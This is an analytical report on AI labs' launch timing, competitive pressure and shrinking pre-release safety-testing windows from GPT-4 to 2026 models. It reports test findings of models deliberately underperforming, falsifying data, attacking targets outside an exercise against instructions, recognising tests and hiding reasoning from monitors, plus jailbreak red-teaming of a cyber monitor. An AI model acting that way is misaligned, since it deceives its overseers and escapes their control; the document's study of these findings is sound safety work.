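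OpenAI announced something every weekday in this period, so any weekday launch by Google was bound to coincide with an OpenAI announcement. The shared dates are therefore no evidence that either company was reacting to the other. Veo 2 is a more plausible reaction, because Google announced it a week after OpenAI released Sora. ETCentric's *Veo 2 Is Unveiled Weeks After Google Debuted Veo in Preview* (2024) described Google as trying to stay ahead of OpenAI in video. But Google had shown the first Veo seven months earlier and may have been due to replace it anyway.

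OpenAI filled many of the twelve days with small features or products it had already shown, so the campaign's twelve deadlines probably put less strain on testing than twelve major launches would have. Canvas and ChatGPT search had appeared in October, and o1 had been available in preview since September. Apart from the o3 preview, o1 and Sora were the only major model launches, and none of the accounts of the campaign describes testers running out of time on either.

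OpenAI gave Sora to a select group of testers in February 2024 and released it to paying subscribers ten months later, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025). OpenAI lost some of the attention it had won in February because of the wait. An early announcement also gives rivals time to catch up. Digital Trends reported "middling reviews" and pointed out that many competitors already offered similar performance without requiring a $20 or $200 subscription.

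Google's announcement of Veo 2 was further ahead of what users could get. Google said the model could produce clips of more than two minutes in 4K, but the experimental service that offered it had a waiting list and limited clips to eight seconds at 720p, a much lower resolution. Sora allowed 20 seconds at 1080p, so TechCrunch, as ETCentric noted, called Veo 2's superiority "theoretical". Google may have been right about what the model could do, but anyone comparing the two announcements would have got the wrong idea of which product was better that week.

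### The o3 preview

OpenAI kept its most important announcement for the last day. Simon Willison, who covered the broadcast in *Live blog* (2024), was a little disappointed before it began because the title, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", suggested he would not be able to try the model.

The presenters mostly showed test scores. On a set of competition mathematics problems, o3 scored 96.7% and o1 83.3%. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with modest computing power and 87.5% with much more, while o1's best was 32%. Greg Kamradt of the foundation behind ARC-AGI said on the broadcast that the foundation had verified the result. The public therefore had slightly more evidence for this score than OpenAI's own claim, although the foundation was about to develop new tests with the company.

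Altman said OpenAI planned to release a smaller model, o3-mini, around the end of January and the full o3 "shortly after that". In the meantime, the company invited safety researchers to apply for early access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested that they build new tests for dangerous abilities or produce controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model might cause serious harm. VentureBeat reported that applicants had to describe their research and past experience, link to their publications and choose which of the two models they wanted to test.

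The invitation offered outsiders real access to a model before its release, but that access was limited. OpenAI wrote that the programme was "not a replacement" for its formal safety testing. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed the company to read the researchers' prompts and the model's answers, and to withdraw access. Applications closed on 10 January, about three weeks before the planned release of o3-mini. Researchers whom OpenAI had not accepted before the deadline had less than three weeks to get access, build and run a test, and report a problem while OpenAI could still fix it. Those who chose the full o3 had longer, because OpenAI did not release it until April 2025.

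OpenAI publicized o3 before releasing it, as Google had done with Gemini Ultra a year earlier. This let it end the year with record scores, while Google's new reasoning model was still in the news, without having to let anyone use o3 on the day of the announcement. In May, by contrast, it had released the text version of GPT-4o when it announced the model. Altman's rough dates for o3 did create an expectation, but the release he had promised "shortly after" the end of January came in April, and the delay apparently caused little embarrassment.

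As with Ultra, the extra months were for development as well as testing. LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024) reproduces a post in which OpenAI said the scores came from "an early version" of o3. Some outside testers had little time with the later version before its release. Previewing an unfinished model also makes its scores harder to check, since the released product may differ from the version that produced them.

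### Gemini 3 and the code red

A year later, OpenAI was worried about falling behind. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine and other products the same day. The model beat OpenAI's best model on many benchmarks. Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

On Monday 1 December, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a code red. He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), and postponed other projects, including advertising and AI agents. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman also told staff OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it had beaten Gemini 3 in the company's own tests. That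 model was GPT-5.2.

The press noted the reversal, since Google had declared a code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. But inside OpenAI the term was less dramatic than it sounded. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before, when it wanted a "focusing effort on one particular topic" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Altman expected to declare one "once maybe twice a year for a long time", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI has gone 'code red' multiple times*.

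Chen's explanation makes panic less likely, but a routine way of concentrating staff on one product can also be a routine response to competitors. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had declared earlier code reds over the Chinese company DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude. They also quoted Altman as saying of rivals, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen."

A code red could leave safety testers with less time because of the pressure to improve ChatGPT quickly, but postponing other products might free people to help them. The reports do not mention whether safety staff changed jobs. OpenAI did delay one feature over a safety problem. It had promised adult content for December 2025, then postponed it to early 2026 because it was still working out how to identify teenagers without misclassifying adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*.

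The main motive seems to have been to keep users and the money they bring. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report, connected the code red with the $1.4 trillion of deals that OpenAI had to pay for. Altman was also willing to delay advertising revenue, which suggests that he cared more about ChatGPT's position than about the next few months' income. Competition for attention played a part too, though it probably does not explain the whole code red. On 16 December OpenAI released an image generator that, according to Kahn and colleagues, was designed to show that the company could match the "buzz" around Google's Nano Banana.

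### Did OpenAI move the date of GPT-5.2?

Tom Warren of The Verge reported in early December that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in the month but had moved it forward to 9 December because of Gemini 3. 9to5Mac, which summarised his report, pointed out how soon this would be after GPT-5.1. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August and GPT-5.1 on 12 November, 97 days later. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1.

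Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, rejected the idea that this was a hurried response. She said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", and that OpenAI had worked on the model "for many months". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, added that business customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for "several weeks", which would mean a working version existed before Altman's memo.

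Independent evidence supports that part of her account. Matt Shumer, an outside tester, said he had had access since 25 November, six days before the memo and 16 days before the release. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the release "wasn't all that rushed".

However, a model can take many months to build and still come out two weeks earlier than planned. Simo's quoted words also don't deny that the date moved. The code red is unlikely to have been the reason for the date, because the memo that declared it already promised the model for the following week. But Gemini 3 had been out for 13 days by then, and OpenAI could have changed its plans in late November. Company executives told Axios and other reporters that GPT-5.2 should not be seen as a response to Gemini 3. That is hard to reconcile with a memo in which Altman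 assured staff that the new model beat Gemini 3.

The Verge was probably right that OpenAI brought the release forward, though its report relied on unnamed sources and the model came out two days after the date they gave. OpenAI had reason to deny rushing, since it was already facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users, and another family sued on the day of the launch. OpenAI's schedule from mid-November would show whether the date moved. If the original date was in December, OpenAI gained at most 20 days by moving it.

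The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time and executives had overruled them. This resembles what happened with GPT-4o, except that safety teams made the earlier request. This time the employees wanted to develop the model further, according to both Mowshowitz and IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*. Mowshowitz added that the report could describe reckless haste or could mean that three employees out of 25 wanted to wait.

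Early complaints about GPT-5.2 were consistent with a product that needed more work. Many of the users Mowshowitz quoted found it very capable but slow, cold and argumentative. OpenAI reportedly planned another release in January to improve the model's speed and personality. If the company did hurry, the main effect customers noticed may have been lower quality.

### What the safety results show

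OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5.2 on the day of the model's release, in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). GPT-5.2 came as Instant, a fast version, and Thinking, which reasons before it answers. The table compares each version with its GPT-5.1 predecessor.

| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in difficult conversations | Generally level or better | Generally level or better |
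| Self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance | Better | Better |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) | Better | Worse |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Much better | Much better |
| Accuracy and safety on health questions | Similar | Similar |
| Deceiving users in real traffic | Less often, 1.6% of the time | No result given |

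These results suggest that OpenAI did not skip safety work on GPT-5.2. The model improved most clearly on self-harm and emotional reliance, where GPT-5.1 had been weak and OpenAI was facing lawsuits. Two outside organisations also tested the Thinking version. Irregular, a security company, measured its skill at cyberattacks, and Apollo Research concluded that it was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

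Some of the improvements are less impressive than they look. OpenAI took its prompt injection tests from the same data it had used in training, so they do not measure how the model would handle a new kind of attack. Deception fell in ordinary use but rose in some artificial tests. For example, when OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent an answer. OpenAI attributed part of this to prompts that allowed only a number as the answer, which left the model no room to object.

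The jailbreak result is the best candidate for improvement with more time. OpenAI found that faulty grading explained some of Instant's lower score. The rest appeared to be a real decline on requests for help with illicit activities, which OpenAI said it would "investigate for future updates". It therefore released Instant with a known weakness that it had not fully explained. The weakness was modest, since Instant still did better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, and it is unclear whether another two weeks would have been enough to fix it.

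OpenAI does not give the dates or length of its tests, so the results can't show whether it shortened them. In April 2026, more than four months after the release, OpenAI added a section on how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking, and in some tests it deliberately underperformed without revealing this in its reasoning. Users had relied on the model for months before OpenAI published these findings. However, the delay doesn't prove that OpenAI rushed the release, because some of the test methods were new and researchers described one of them only in 2026.

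The stakes were also fairly low. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 about as capable as an existing model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at cyberattacks and AI research, and it kept the biological safeguards it already used. Mowshowitz saw no sign of recklessness in this case and worried more about the pace. He wrote that if OpenAI released a new model every month, it was hard to believe that each would get "the proper safety attention". Frequent small updates let a lab reuse its tests but leave less time to investigate an odd result before the next model arrives.

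### A smaller threat than OpenAI feared

On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had "had less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared", according to another article by Keegan. Altman had a reason to sound calm, because he was on television to discuss a $1 billion investment from Disney. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, found that visits to Gemini rose by 14.3% in November while visits to ChatGPT fell, though ChatGPT still had more than four times as many visits.

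If Altman was right, OpenAI reorganised its work around a threat it had overestimated. Such a mistake matters for safety even when, as here, it seems to have caused no serious harm. The example with two labs implies that a lab that overestimates what it will lose to a rival will accept more risk than it should, and it has to decide before usage figures can show the actual loss. Altman sent his memo less than two weeks after Gemini 3 became available.

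### Why December?

The crowding in December 2024 went well beyond OpenAI and Google. Breunig (2024), in *The new 'line go up' in AI*, listed new models from Meta and Microsoft and wrote that the previous eleven months felt like a quiet build-up. Willison (2025), in *Weeknotes*, noted that the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had more news between the end of OpenAI's campaign on 20 December and the new year. December 2025 was busy too. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in December* (2025) included the launch of Gemini 3 Flash.

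The holidays are the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's 2024 campaign, which had a Christmas-themed name and a Santa mode. They explain the 2025 release less well. OpenAI was responding to competition that had intensified in November, and it had already started releasing models about a month apart, which made a December release likely regardless of the holidays.

Annual targets are another plausible cause, since managers may want to finish a project before the year ends. Business Insider joked that December was the time for AI companies to show what they had been working on all year. But none of the accounts of these launches mentions bonuses or internal goals due in December. OpenAI missed the one public deadline they include, its promise of adult content by December 2025.

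Launching just before a holiday could also be dangerous if fewer people are at work when users discover a problem. The reporting on the two Decembers contains no evidence that this happened. Kahn and colleagues mention only that OpenAI set its code red to last eight weeks, which it called longer than usual "because of the holidays", and Goldman speculated that employees might have to cancel their plans. A code red could mean that more people than usual were working. Testing this would require comparing how quickly labs fix reported flaws in late December and in other months, but the labs do not publish those figures. The o3 preview avoided the risk because the public had no access to the model over Christmas.

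## How long safety testing lasted, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Since the start of 2025, the known testing periods for outside evaluators have ranged from three days to two weeks. That is a steep fall, but most of it seems to have happened in one step, and the figures do not all measure the same thing. For many recent models, the length of testing is unclear.

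### The Financial Times report of April 2025

A month after GPT-4 came out, the Financial Times (2023) reported that outside specialists recruited by OpenAI had spent six months red-teaming the model. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. Once he had connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found a place to make the compound. These findings allowed OpenAI to block such answers before the wider release.

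On 11 April 2025, the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days for safety testing. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The model at issue was o3, which OpenAI released five days later. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quotes a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

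Windows Central reported that GPT-4's testers discovered dangerous capabilities two months into their work, so testers with only a week would probably have missed them.

The newspaper's sources also criticised what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to checking whether fine-tuning (specialised extra training) could make its models more useful for purposes such as building biological weapons. These checks require custom datasets and outside experts, and OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test an earlier version of a model, known as a checkpoint, and then release a later one.

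OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning tests. Its reply answers the complaint about speed better than the complaint about fine-tuning, because automating some tests doesn't make up for leaving others out.

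The eight sources were anonymous, but METR's account supports their main point. METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for only a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025, according to a copy of METR's report kept by Longterm Wiki.

### Testing windows since GPT-4

Most of the other known figures for testing time come from evaluators and system cards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) collected two for Anthropic's Claude models in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one for Apollo Research's testing.

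For several models, the tester is known but the length of the testing is not. METR tested GPT-5, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), and later GPT-5.6 Sol, on which METR (2026) published a separate report. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic cites METR's tests in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos with safeguards for public use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested Mythos 5, but had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

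| Model | Tester | Length | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Outside red team | Six months | Unknown | Financial Times |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | One week | Earlier | Longterm Wiki |
| o3 (2025) | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days, sometimes under a week | Earlier in some tests | City AM, The Decoder |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | External evaluators | One week | Unknown | Charnock and colleagues |
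| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Unknown | Unknown | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI, Apollo | Under a week | Unknown | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | METR | Two weeks | Earlier, then final | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Unknown | Final | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (2026) | METR, UK AISI | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic, eWeek |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo | Three days | Near-final | OpenAI |
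| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | UK AISI, SecureBio, Irregular | Unknown | Pre-release | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (2026) | METR | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | METR | Unknown | Unknown | METR |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and later | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Tests of unknown length were not necessarily short. The known lengths are also hard to compare. The six months for GPT-4 cover the whole red-teaming effort, while the three days for Astra cover one organisation's work. OpenAI itself spent much longer on Astra, delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test its protections. The table could list either ten weeks or one week for GPT-4o, depending on whether it counted red-teaming or the final tests. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page, calculates that evaluation time fell by more than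 95% between GPT-4 and o3. The arithmetic is right, but the two figures may not cover the same work.

Even a single figure can mislead. METR published a dated log of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025:

- On 4 November it received an early checkpoint, and on 7 November another one.
- On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was the final version.
- On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally run its tests again.
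- On 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report to review. It published the report on 19 November.

METR therefore had about two days between the bug notice and its first draft, and nearly all its published results date from after the notice. It could still use the earlier days to set up its tests and study the early checkpoint's failures. But its time with a working final model was much closer to GPT-4o's final week than "two weeks" suggests.

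### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Outsiders depend on system cards to learn what a lab tested. In 2025, three companies released prominent models without one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. Google had also called Bard experimental two years earlier.

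OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and never published a system card for it. It told TechCrunch this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Skipping the card is reasonable if the lab has already tested a stronger model, but the lab itself decides which models count as frontier. OpenAI continued the practice in 2026, when its system card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not GPT-5.4 Pro.

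xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in late August. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That was a reply to the suspicion that it had done no testing, but not a reason for withholding the results.

None of this proves that the companies cut their testing short. A lab can finish its tests and be slow to write them up, or publish a long report on hurried tests. But a lab that publishes no report has one less reason to test carefully, because outsiders can't notice gaps in the testing. When the Financial Times report came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do. "And they're all in a rush," he said, according to City AM.

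Labs also revise their reports after publishing them. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a test of health advice 19 days after release because it had set up the original test incorrectly. It also maintains a web page for safety results that change after a launch. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* described the page when it was new. People who read only the launch documents will miss these corrections.

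### What testers can find in a week or a month

Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluations and spoke to experts about how much access testers need. They conclude that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. In that time, testers can try basic prompts, run public benchmarks and reuse existing tools, but they usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to the model or repeat one that failed for technical reasons. If a model does badly in such a short test, testers can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or they failed to bring it out.

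With more time, evaluators can build tests for the particular model, fix mistakes and repeat measurements often enough to trust the results. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an appropriate length for most evaluations. But the lab's staff have to support the testers for longer, the release may slip, and the model may change so much in four weeks that the version tested differs from the one users get.

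The paper assumes that the number of testers stays the same, so more days mean more hours of expert work. A lab could make up for some lost time by paying for a bigger team. The conclusions also rest on judgement, because nobody has given some evaluators a week and others a month with the same model and compared what each group found.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of testing could matter. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that takes 60 days of testing to find on average, and that testers have the same chance of finding it each day until they do. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60). The table also gives two variations, one in which testers spend the first five days setting up and one in which automated tools make the search ten times faster.

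| Length of testing | Chance of finding the flaw | With five days of setting up | With a search ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5% | 0% | 39% |
| 7 days | 11% | 3% | 69% |
| 28 days | 37% | 32% | 99% |
| 180 days | 95% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The 60-day average was chosen to resemble the two months that GPT-4's testers needed, though one discovery can't establish an average. A flaw that takes two days to find on average would turn up within a week 97% of the time, so a short window does the most harm when flaws are subtle. Setup takes five days however long the window is, which removes most of the value of a one-week test but almost none of the value of a six-month test. Practice runs, like those before GPT-4o's final tests, can therefore help a lot.

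Apollo had three days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, and for two of them it could run large numbers of tests while reading the model's written reasoning. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether it would behave as its developers intended, partly because the testing time was limited. Astra also often wrote that it was being tested, in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, so it might have behaved better than it would in real use.

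UK AISI also had unfinished work when OpenAI released Astra. It gave the model very difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. The model often suspected that the environment was a simulation, and the institute was still running experiments on whether this affected its actions when OpenAI published the system card. OpenAI might have had an answer before the launch if it had waited a few more weeks.

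More time would not solve every problem with testing, however. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number reliable. It also warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from the systems that monitor them. It said testers could not check for this in a traditional pre-release evaluation of any length, because they would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

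### Could less time be enough?

Labs can argue that GPT-4 needed six months because it was a big jump, and that most later models are smaller steps. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max supports this. The model could handle tasks of about 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR called it a low-risk incremental improvement, so METR could build on its earlier assessment of GPT-5 instead of starting again.

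A lab has to test a new model to find out how big a step it is from the last one. Apollo had three days with Astra, which was more than a small step from GPT-5.6 Sol, generally released about two months earlier. In an internal security test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, while Sol had broken into one. Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. On reasoning of moderate length, it followed instructions about its own reasoning 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol.

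When a test result is uncertain, a lab can also assume the higher level of risk. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cyber ability without definitive evidence that it did, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It could then add the stronger safeguards without first establishing whether the model had that ability. This saves time measuring the danger, but testers still have to check whether the safeguards work.

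A short final testing window matters less if testers have followed the model throughout its training. Early checkpoints can expose problems with the tests themselves. In one biology evaluation, some early versions of Astra inferred from the name of a setting that each question had a single right answer, which helped persuade OpenAI to retire the test. But models can also change late in training. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards successful answers, so testing only an early checkpoint would have underestimated that ability.

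Automation is the best argument for shorter testing periods, and that argument was much stronger by 2026 than when OpenAI made it in reply to the Financial Times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of chip time searching for universal jailbreaks, which work on many subjects. With 10,000 chips, that search would take about three days. To forecast how often the new model would break OpenAI's rules, the company also had it write the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counted the violations. When OpenAI checked this method on GPT-5.5, the forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates.

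Automated searches are best at finding more examples of problems people have already thought of, and people still need to check the results. OpenAI had Astra attack a web browser with no human guidance, and it succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then noticed that the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they had the model try again, which took another 12 hours.

Labs can also continue testing after release. OpenAI planned to keep its automated red-teaming running after it released GPT-5.6, and to fix jailbreaks as people reported them. This works for flaws that a company can repair quickly, but it helps less if the first person to find a flaw uses it to do serious damage, or if people have already downloaded the model.

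Outsiders may also find a released model harder to test than an unreleased one. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's safeguards refused some of their prompts and sent others to a weaker model. Some testers held back their private questions because Anthropic would keep the questions for 30 days. Before release, a lab can give evaluators a version without such safeguards, as OpenAI did for METR with GPT-5.6 Sol.

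For these reasons, a week of testing in 2026 is worth more than a week in 2023, particularly for a small update to a model that testers know well. But they don't justify giving only three days to one of the few outside groups checking whether OpenAI's most capable model deceives people.

### Is there a trend, and did rivalry cause it?

The known testing periods were much shorter after GPT-4, but they did not shrink steadily. From February 2025 to September 2026, they went from one week to days, back to one week, then to under a week, two weeks and three days. These few figures cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, and different testers did different work. The fairest comparison is between periods with the same evaluator and the same lab. METR had one week with an earlier version of GPT-4.5 and, nine months later, two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including its final version. That is an improvement,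 though both periods were short.

According to The Decoder, the Financial Times' sources blamed competition, saying that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The timing fits, since GPT-4's red-teaming began before ChatGPT set off the race. But labs were also releasing many more models. METR lists one report made in partnership with AI companies in 2023 and six in 2025. An evaluator with a fairly small staff could not spend half a year on each of six models, even if no lab were in a hurry. Competition is probably one reason for the growing number of releases too.

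It is harder to tell whether labs were competing for attention or for customers. The newspaper's sources spoke of keeping pace with competitors in general, and GPT-4o's final week is still the only short testing period that good evidence links to a rival's publicity. Other causes are plausible in some cases. eWeek could not explain why UK AISI had no early access to Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had recently paused some outside cybersecurity tests after failures in its security controls.

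Astra is the hardest case to explain by rushing alone. Apollo had three days to test it, the shortest testing period of known length, even though OpenAI had delayed parts of the release by several weeks for safety reasons. Perhaps OpenAI was still changing the model for most of that time and had a near-final version to share only at the end. If so, delaying a launch helps outside testers only if the lab also stops changing the model early enough for them to use the extra time.

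## Launches on the same day in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI released major models within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026 and launched on the same day again on 22 September. In February, Anthropic reportedly launched 15 minutes earlier than planned, a change too small to affect testing and hard to explain except as competition for attention. A separate dispute followed over whether OpenAI had broken its own safety rules, but those rules covered how OpenAI used its model internally, so delaying the launch would not by itself have satisfied them. Most of the year's other closely timed launches could be due to chance or to causes other than publicity.

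### Fifteen minutes on 5 February

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. In *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), Constellation Research called them "dueling models" and wrote that both companies were targeting a broader range of professional work. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*, the companies were about to show competing advertisements during that Sunday's Super Bowl, and their executives had been criticising each other in public.

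Anthropic had reportedly planned to launch at 10 a.m. but launched 15 minutes early. Launching early could win it the first headlines and social media posts. It could hardly have affected sales, since businesses take much longer than 15 minutes to choose a supplier, and it did nothing for Anthropic's technology. Publicity is therefore almost the only plausible motive here, whereas in the earlier cases it was mixed with money and technical prestige.

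The same change doesn't show whether testing was rushed. By the morning of a launch, a lab has normally chosen the final version and written the system card, so 15 more minutes would not have let anyone finish a test. It matters more when each company settled on 5 February and whether it had earlier planned a later date. If either had brought its launch forward by two weeks in January, the 15-minute change would not reveal it.

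Anthropic may not have gained much attention either. Constellation Research and OODA Loop each covered both launches in one article, and Constellation Research's headline named Anthropic first while OODA Loop's named OpenAI first. Two headlines are a tiny sample, but they look more like an even split than the 10 units and 2 units in the two-lab example.

The Super Bowl might explain why both companies chose that week. Both were paying to reach its large television audience on 8 February, so they had reason to release a new product beforehand. They could have chosen the same day independently and competed only over the exact time of release.

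### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber ability. Under its Preparedness Framework, this means a model could remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests, which no earlier model had done. In one test, it broke into 12 of 15 simulated networks, while GPT-5.2-Codex broke into eight.

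OpenAI restricted the release in response. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could write and debug software with the model, but OpenAI delayed full access through its API, which lets developers automate a model at scale. OpenAI also limited some sensitive security uses to vetted professionals. Developers were the main customers for a coding model, so the restrictions probably cost OpenAI some revenue, but it still launched the model on the same day as Anthropic's.

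According to the OpenAI system card, Irregular and Apollo Research each examined a near-final version of the model, and the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had early access. Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor meant to block dangerous cyber requests. But they did so between December 2025 and January 2026, when the monitor was attached to older models, the last of which was GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results significantly.

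The red-teamers found plenty of weaknesses:

- In 1,375 hours, they submitted 21 attempts at a universal jailbreak. Six worked on all six test requests, and another 14 worked partially.
- In the other 2,151 hours, they looked for harmful material that the monitor failed to block, and confirmed 132 cases.
- The UK institute needed only about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak of its own. When it allowed up to 200 attempts at each request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests.

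OpenAI concluded that the monitor still needed strengthening but that these findings should not block the launch. It argued that the monitor was one of several protections, that OpenAI could also ban abusive users, and that it would fix the gaps over time. But OpenAI knew about the flaws before the launch, and a delay would have given it time to fix some of them. There is no evidence that it refused a delay because of Anthropic. The system card gives no dates for the work of Irregular, Apollo or the government institutes, so it does not show whether they had enough time.

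### The Midas Project's complaint

Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. If true, this would also have broken SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

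The missing safeguards were against misalignment, which here means a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or otherwise working against them. A model that is good at hacking might be able to disable the systems that monitor it. The OpenAI framework lists the risk and the safeguards for High cyber ability in separate columns. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the risk column, however, the danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

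OpenAI said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models with both abilities. In the launch-day system card, it said it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's own findings.

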